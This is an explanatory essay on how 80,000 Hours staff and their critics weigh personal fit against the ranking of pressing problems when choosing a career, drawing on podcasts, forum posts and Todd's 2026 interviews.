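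Most tests of fit take much less than six months. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends starting with a few hours of reading and a conversation with someone in the field, then doing about 20 more hours of reading and interviews. The next step is a project of one to four weeks, such as volunteering or applying for jobs, and only then an internship or a degree. Staff particularly like job applications as a test, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work. They also suggest averaging at least five experts' opinions, since any one expert could easily be wrong.

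### Who should work on what?

Because of diminishing returns, the case for following the ranking weakens when many people follow it together. Todd worked through the consequences in August 2018 in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, with an example about two people, Carlie and Dave. The numbers are the units of impact that each would have in two kinds of work:

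| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, both should do it, for a total impact of 11. But if each field needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of eight, because swapping them would give only six. Dave then has less impact than he would in outreach, and his fit is also worse, since he is 50% as good as Carlie at research and 57% as good at outreach. Research is still his comparative advantage because he gives up less impact by doing it than she would.

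This works only if people respond to one another. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research. Todd thought the effective altruism community was responsive enough for comparative advantage to matter, partly because it had an unusual mix of skills, with far more philosophers than the general population. He suggested a very rough extension of the formula:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

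Relative fit is how good someone would be at a role compared with others in the community. It is much harder to judge than personal fit, because it depends on how good everyone else would be at all of their options. Todd therefore advised people to start with the job in which they would have the most impact on their own, and to adjust only if they had evidence about the other people. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, a post on the EA Forum, is more sceptical, arguing that cases like Carlie and Dave's are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. That seems right for one person choosing between two jobs, but comparative advantage is more useful for deciding how a large group should divide itself between problems.

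For the community as a whole, 80,000 Hours suggests that perhaps 50% of people should focus on the top issues and 30% on secondary ones, with the other 20% spread over 30 or more promising areas. Staff don't derive these percentages, and diminishing returns alone would not obviously produce them. If returns are logarithmic, a problem that is ten times as pressing as the next stays ahead until the effort on it has grown tenfold. But staff also want some people to explore other problems in case one turns out to be better, build expertise the community may need if priorities change, and meet people in other fields who might want to help.

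A split like this gives fit a clear role even for people who fully accept the ranking. The ranking influences how many people should work on each problem, and fit helps determine who they should be. If half the community should work on something other than the top issues, it makes sense for that half to include the people who would be much better at something else. Staff often encourage biologists to work on pandemics instead of AI for this reason.

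### High-impact jobs that someone would be bad at

In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours is firmest about very poor fit. Its staff write in the chapter on fit that "we'd never recommend taking a high-impact job that you'd be bad at", however good the job seems in the abstract. They also still advise choosing between promising options by fit.

"Never" is stronger than the formula implies. Someone a fifth as productive as the typical candidate, in a job that does ten times as much good as the alternative, would still do twice as much good as an average person in the other job. But the formula leaves out what would happen if they turned the job down. If a typical candidate would have taken it instead, hiring someone a fifth as productive loses four-fifths of the good the job could have done. The guide's advice is therefore right for a job with plenty of capable applicants, even if the problem is far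 more pressing than any other, but it is less clearly right for a job that would otherwise stay unfilled.

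## How did staff explain the balance, and what did critics say?

Todd and Wiblin discussed the balance at length in a podcast episode recorded in November 2019 and published the following March. 80,000 Hours had recently replaced its career guide with a long summary of its "key ideas" as its main source of advice, and the two spent almost three hours going through the summary. In the first 15 minutes, they described two opposite mistakes.

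Todd worried that some readers thought 80,000 Hours always favoured prestigious corporate jobs. Staff had recently come across someone choosing between consulting and a realistic chance of becoming a magician with a major television show in India. Staff preferred the magic because it would be a more impressive achievement and would teach the person how to build an audience in an important country. Todd said that high enough personal fit can make up for a path being less promising in general. The example doesn't really show how staff weighed fit against the problem ranking, though, because neither job addressed a pressing problem.

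Wiblin then described people who give too little weight to the problem. They might think that working on one problem is ten times as effective as working on another, yet choose the less effective one because a job came up sooner or seemed a somewhat better fit. By their own estimate, this is nearly always a mistake, because a somewhat better fit falls far short of a tenfold difference. Someone who waited two years for a job on the more effective problem would make up for the lost work in about ten weeks.

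Todd thought many people accept in principle that problems differ greatly, but that intuition leads them to treat all problems as roughly equal when they compare real jobs. When staff surveyed people about charities that save lives, the typical answer was that the best were only 1.5 to 2 times as effective as the average. Todd and Wiblin would have said at least ten times.

He also gave a figure for the gap, taken from a 2018 survey in which staff asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to compare donations to a long-term future fund and a global health fund. The median answer was that a dollar did about 20 times as much good in the long-term fund, though individual answers varied by a factor of ten in each direction. Todd noted that these leaders probably already leaned towards long-term causes. If the same ratio held for careers, someone would need to be about 20 times better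 suited to global health to choose it.

Todd nevertheless said that fit "sometimes" wins. Later in the episode he explained that most people would not stick with most careers, so their expected impact in those is close to zero, while in a few careers they might be exceptional. Wiblin added that most of a person's impact probably comes more than a decade into the future, and that he knew nobody who had spent ten years in a career they hated when they had other serious options. If people instead did as much good in their first years as in their later ones, quitting early would not matter much, because with a 20-fold gap, two years of average work on the better problem would equal a 40-year career on the other.

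Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had contributed to the neglect of fit. Ordinary careers advice is mostly about fit, so staff concentrated on everything else, and people who read a lot of their advice sometimes underrated fit as a result. But when Wiblin asked how often someone should work on a lower-priority problem because it fits them better, Todd only repeated that the two factors multiply and said that a "second tier" path could well be the better choice. He was more definite about one-to-one advising, where he said fit was often the main tie-breaker once someone had several promising options.

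### A list of jobs that few people could get

Todd also told listeners not to read too much into the rankings, which were meant to help people think of ideas and were not a list of the best careers for everyone. Many readers had treated them as such a list. Earlier in 2019, someone described on the EA Forum how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruism organisation. The writer had heard that the movement had "talent gaps" and had assumed that a generally capable person would find work fairly easily. Many others shared the frustration and felt that the community valued other ways of doing good less.

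A writer who was due to join 80,000 Hours that September responded in a personal capacity and accepted that the advice had probably contributed to the problem. Staff knew most about jobs at organisations close to them, so those jobs appeared more often on the site, even when better ones existed elsewhere. They had used "talent gaps" to mean shortages of particular skills, which a bright generalist might not have. They had also begun to write more for mid-career people, which discouraged younger readers. The writer thought the best job for most people was outside the movement's organisations.

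More broadly, the writer argued that readers imagined a single list of careers ranked by impact and judged themselves by their place on it. No such list can exist because what one person achieves depends on what others do, which the writer illustrated by asking whether Norman Borlaug or his mother had more impact. Each person has a different list, containing only the jobs open to them, and should aim for the top of it.

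This is a good answer to anyone who feels like a failure for not getting a famous job. It also explains how someone can agree with the problem ranking and still put a different problem at the top of their own list. But the writer conceded that working out what is on a personal list is really hard, and the frustrated applicants needed help with that most. By November, Todd was telling listeners to look beyond effective altruism organisations, and the job board had grown to almost 300 positions.

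### Karnofsky's case for starting with skills

In a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky advised people early in their careers to start by asking which aptitude they could become really good at, meaning a broad kind of skill such as running organisations, doing research, communicating ideas or rising through a government. He said they could work out which problem mattered most in their "spare time". Wiblin, who interviewed him, told listeners that this emphasis was fairly different from 80,000 Hours' own, and that Karnofsky's organisation was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

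Karnofsky thought most people are wrong about where they will be in ten years. He compared two project managers, one who hopes to work at an effective altruism organisation and one who only wants to find out whether they are good at managing projects. If those organisations turn out not to need project managers, the first person's plan has failed, while the second has a skill that might be useful at an AI company. As in 2013, he doubted that differences between causes are predictable enough to outweigh differences in fit, but he then softened this, saying the two are at least "quite competitive".

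Wiblin objected that knowledge and contacts in a field like AI or biosecurity are valuable in themselves and don't transfer easily. Karnofsky agreed about policy advisers, who need to build expertise in their subject at some point. He said that managers can move more freely, and that many of the best AI scientists he knew had started in physics or biology and caught up remarkably fast.

Wiblin also worried that people who could never be exceptional at anything might turn down an important job they would do well in order to pursue whatever they were best at. They could then end up neither working on an important problem nor getting the rewards of being a star. Karnofsky replied that the benefits scale down, so being good is still much better than being okay. But he was talking only about the aptitudes on his list, which he considered roughly comparable in importance, and he did not advise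 people to do just anything they were good at. In effect, he had also made a shortlist before telling people to choose by fit, though he shortlisted skills rather than problems and careers, as 80,000 Hours does.

Earlier in the same conversation, Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI, so Wiblin asked how he could tell people not to worry much about which problem they were learning about. Karnofsky said that his approach was "only one framework" and that people should consider several. He said that someone who shared his views and had two exciting job offers should take the one in AI, even if it was less exciting, but should take the other if the AI job was dull and would teach them little. He described his overall view as a weighted average. In his example, someone who would barely finish a PhD in AI but could be the best player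 in the NBA should play basketball. In almost every real case, though, he would recommend AI research over basketball to a person who wanted a lot of impact.

Karnofsky drew his evidence from how people he admired had built their careers. His wife, Daniela, had learned to manage people at technology companies before she moved into AI. He said that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would have worked on methods that turned out not to be very useful. Wiblin replied that he and many people he knew had chosen jobs for their impact early on and had done well, although they had also expected to flourish in them. Both men were describing people who had succeeded, so neither could show which order works better for a typical graduate.

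Karnofsky's plan also depends on people moving to an important problem later. He considered readiness to switch very valuable but hard to maintain, because it takes savings, contact with others who care about the same problems and a willingness to take a large pay cut. Someone who has become excellent at a comfortable job has a lot to give up, so some people who start by building skills will probably never make the move.

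### What advisers saw

80,000 Hours' advisers met people who had made each of the mistakes that Todd and Wiblin described. In another podcast episode, *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, Lawsen described people who saw technical AI safety research at the top of a list and concluded that they had to do it. Lawsen called this a disadvantage of ranked lists. Some of these people would not be very good at the research, and others might be good at it but would hate it and quit after a couple of years. Lawsen suggested they ask who is best placed to do which job, because people are good at different things and nobody can match the most able person to the most important job and work down from there.

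In an 80,000 Hours newsletter from July 2023, *Why many people underrate investigating the problem they work on*, an adviser wrote that people often assumed they couldn't help with AI risk because they had no aptitude for machine learning or no interest in it. They therefore didn't try to find out whether the problem was important. The adviser thought they were wrong to rule themselves out, because many roles that reduce the risk need no technical background.

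Both groups treated AI risk as if it were a single job. People who believe working on AI risk means doing technical research will either force themselves into it or dismiss the whole problem, depending on how good they think they are at maths.

A wider choice of jobs doesn't remove the conflict for everyone. The newsletter gave the example of Gregory Lewis, who had written for the site about biological risks. Lewis thought AI risk was probably the most pressing problem in the world, but decided he was better suited to preventing catastrophic pandemics, partly because he had trained as a doctor. His case is fairly easy because pandemics are also near the top of 80,000 Hours' list, so his better fit only had to outweigh a small difference in ranking. A doctor better suited to a much lower-ranked problem would have a harder choice.

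The adviser had also met people who took jobs on a problem only because they had heard it was important. They struggled to believe in the organisation's approach, and some lost motivation or burned out. This suggests that personal fit depends partly on whether someone has thought the problem through for themselves. The newsletter's other example was Lennart Heim, who knew a lot about computer hardware but assumed that if his knowledge were useful for reducing AI risk, someone would already be using it that way. He later realised that nobody was, and began to work on it himself.

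A commenter on the Lawsen interview suggested that the website warn readers that not everyone has to work on AI. Lawsen, who had left 80,000 Hours by then, pointed out that the second paragraph of the page on pressing problems already consisted entirely of caveats, and thought that more could seem patronising. The commenter replied that they mostly skip caveats because effective altruist writing contains so many, and that telling readers exactly how the advice could harm them would help more. That seems right, because a reader who feels obliged to do technical research learns little from a general statement that the rankings are uncertain. Lawsen also thought these mistakes were much more common among people who read a lot of effective altruist material, a small share of the site's readers, which agrees with what Todd had said in 2019.

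### Is fit an excuse?

Some critics thought that people in the movement gave fit too much weight. Joris wrote the forum post *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* after meeting many newcomers at an event. Many of them planned to work on climate change or gender equality, which they had cared about before they discovered effective altruism. They argued that because they had studied the subject and felt motivated by it, their fit was excellent and the work must be the best thing they could do. Joris suspected that they overestimated their fit, underestimated the differences between problems, or cared more about their particular cause than about doing the most good. Joris advised people to find high-impact options first and then consider fit.

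A commenter said that personal fit makes a convenient excuse because it is imprecise, it depends on many things that are hard to measure, and people can claim to know their own abilities better than anyone else does. Someone who wants to reach a particular answer can therefore rate their fit as high as they need to.

Others defended the newcomers. One pointed out that a climate activist who moved reluctantly into AI safety would have to compete with people who already had expertise and found the subject fascinating. Another argued that a researcher at GiveWell might do much the same work as whoever would otherwise have got the job, but could transform a charity that works on gender equality. These replies show that motivation and experience are part of fit, but not that the activist's fit is good enough to make up for a large gap between problems, which was Joris's main point. A third reply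 was that nobody seems to accuse people of motivated reasoning when they work on AI interpretability because they already liked it. That is fair, although if the ranking is right, such people lose less if they are wrong about their fit.

An 80,000 Hours staff member agreed that caring about an issue improves a person's fit, but said that many other things also affect fit and that fit is only one factor in the decision.

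Another forum writer went further than Joris, and guessed that more than half of effective altruists give too much weight to fit and experience when choosing what to work on. The writer recommended choosing a problem without considering fit, then ruling out options that fit badly. The writer argued that many of the most important fields are new, so someone who switches can catch up quickly, and that people who can't do the research can manage, advocate or donate. The writer gave no data for the estimate and warned that the advice contradicted more experienced advisers. A commenter objected that not everyone can have one of the few exceptional jobs, and that what matters is for the best-suited person to do each one. The writer answered that everyone still has a best path among their own options, which is close to what the incoming staff member had argued in 2019. The writer and the commenter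 disagreed mainly about how much people can change their fit by retraining.

### What Todd said in 2026

Todd gave several interviews in 2026 about the new edition of his book, *80,000 Hours*. In one, on the economics podcast EconTalk, he still told listeners to consider the problem first and to use personal fit to choose from a shortlist.

His example of fit was Fred Mulder, who considered becoming a social worker while he was a student at Oxford but thought he would be terrible at it. On holiday in Paris, Mulder found a chest of Picasso prints, bought them with his graduate stipend and resold them in Britain at a profit. He became an art dealer, donated part of his income and set up a network of donors that has raised many millions of dollars for charity. Fit determined how Mulder helped, but he could still support important causes because money can go to any of them.

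In an 80,000 Hours podcast the same year, Qureshi asked Todd what he would say to people who don't feel suited to work on AI. He replied that their idea of AI work is probably too narrow. When staff surveyed organisations about the people they most needed, many named operations, which covers management, hiring and accounting. Communications and policy were also short of people, and Todd thought it was quite possible to move into such roles within a couple of months. This range of roles makes fit a weaker reason to leave AI than it was in 2017, when most of the demand was for researchers.

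Todd also argued that people can become interested in a subject after they start working on it. Jess Whittlestone, for example, studied philosophy at Oxford and most wanted to continue with it, but couldn't see how she would have much impact. She moved into evidence-based policy and then AI policy, went on to lead the AI policy team at a British think tank, and now finds the work fascinating. On EconTalk, Todd had complained that a lot of careers advice is just stories about successful people. Whittlestone's is another such story, so it shows that interest can develop later but not how often it does.

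If powerful AI arrives soon, people will also have less time to find work that suits them. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd said that an early arrival would make career capital and exploring different jobs less valuable, because people would have fewer years to use what they gain. He still thought everyone should plan for at least five or ten years, and that a year of training that made someone 20% more productive would be worth it even over five. That is slightly too optimistic if they achieve nothing during the training, since four years at 120% come to 4.8 years of work, compared with five without the training.

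Retraining to switch problems can become worthwhile much sooner. Suppose AI is ten times as pressing as someone's current problem and they would need a year of training to work on it. Over ten years, they should switch if their fit for the AI job would be at least a ninth of their fit for the current one. Over two years, it would have to be at least a fifth. A short deadline therefore makes fit more important, but not enough to keep most people from switching to a problem they consider ten times as pressing.

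Todd had faced this choice himself. In 2016, after the AI system AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, he wrote a short call for more people to work on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead, because it suited his skills better, he was still unsure about AI, and a community could move to another problem if priorities changed. He told Qureshi that he almost wishes he had taken his own advice, because people who did now often hold senior positions at important nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He has worked directly on AI for the last few years, which he attributed to AI now seeming closer rather than to a change in his skills.
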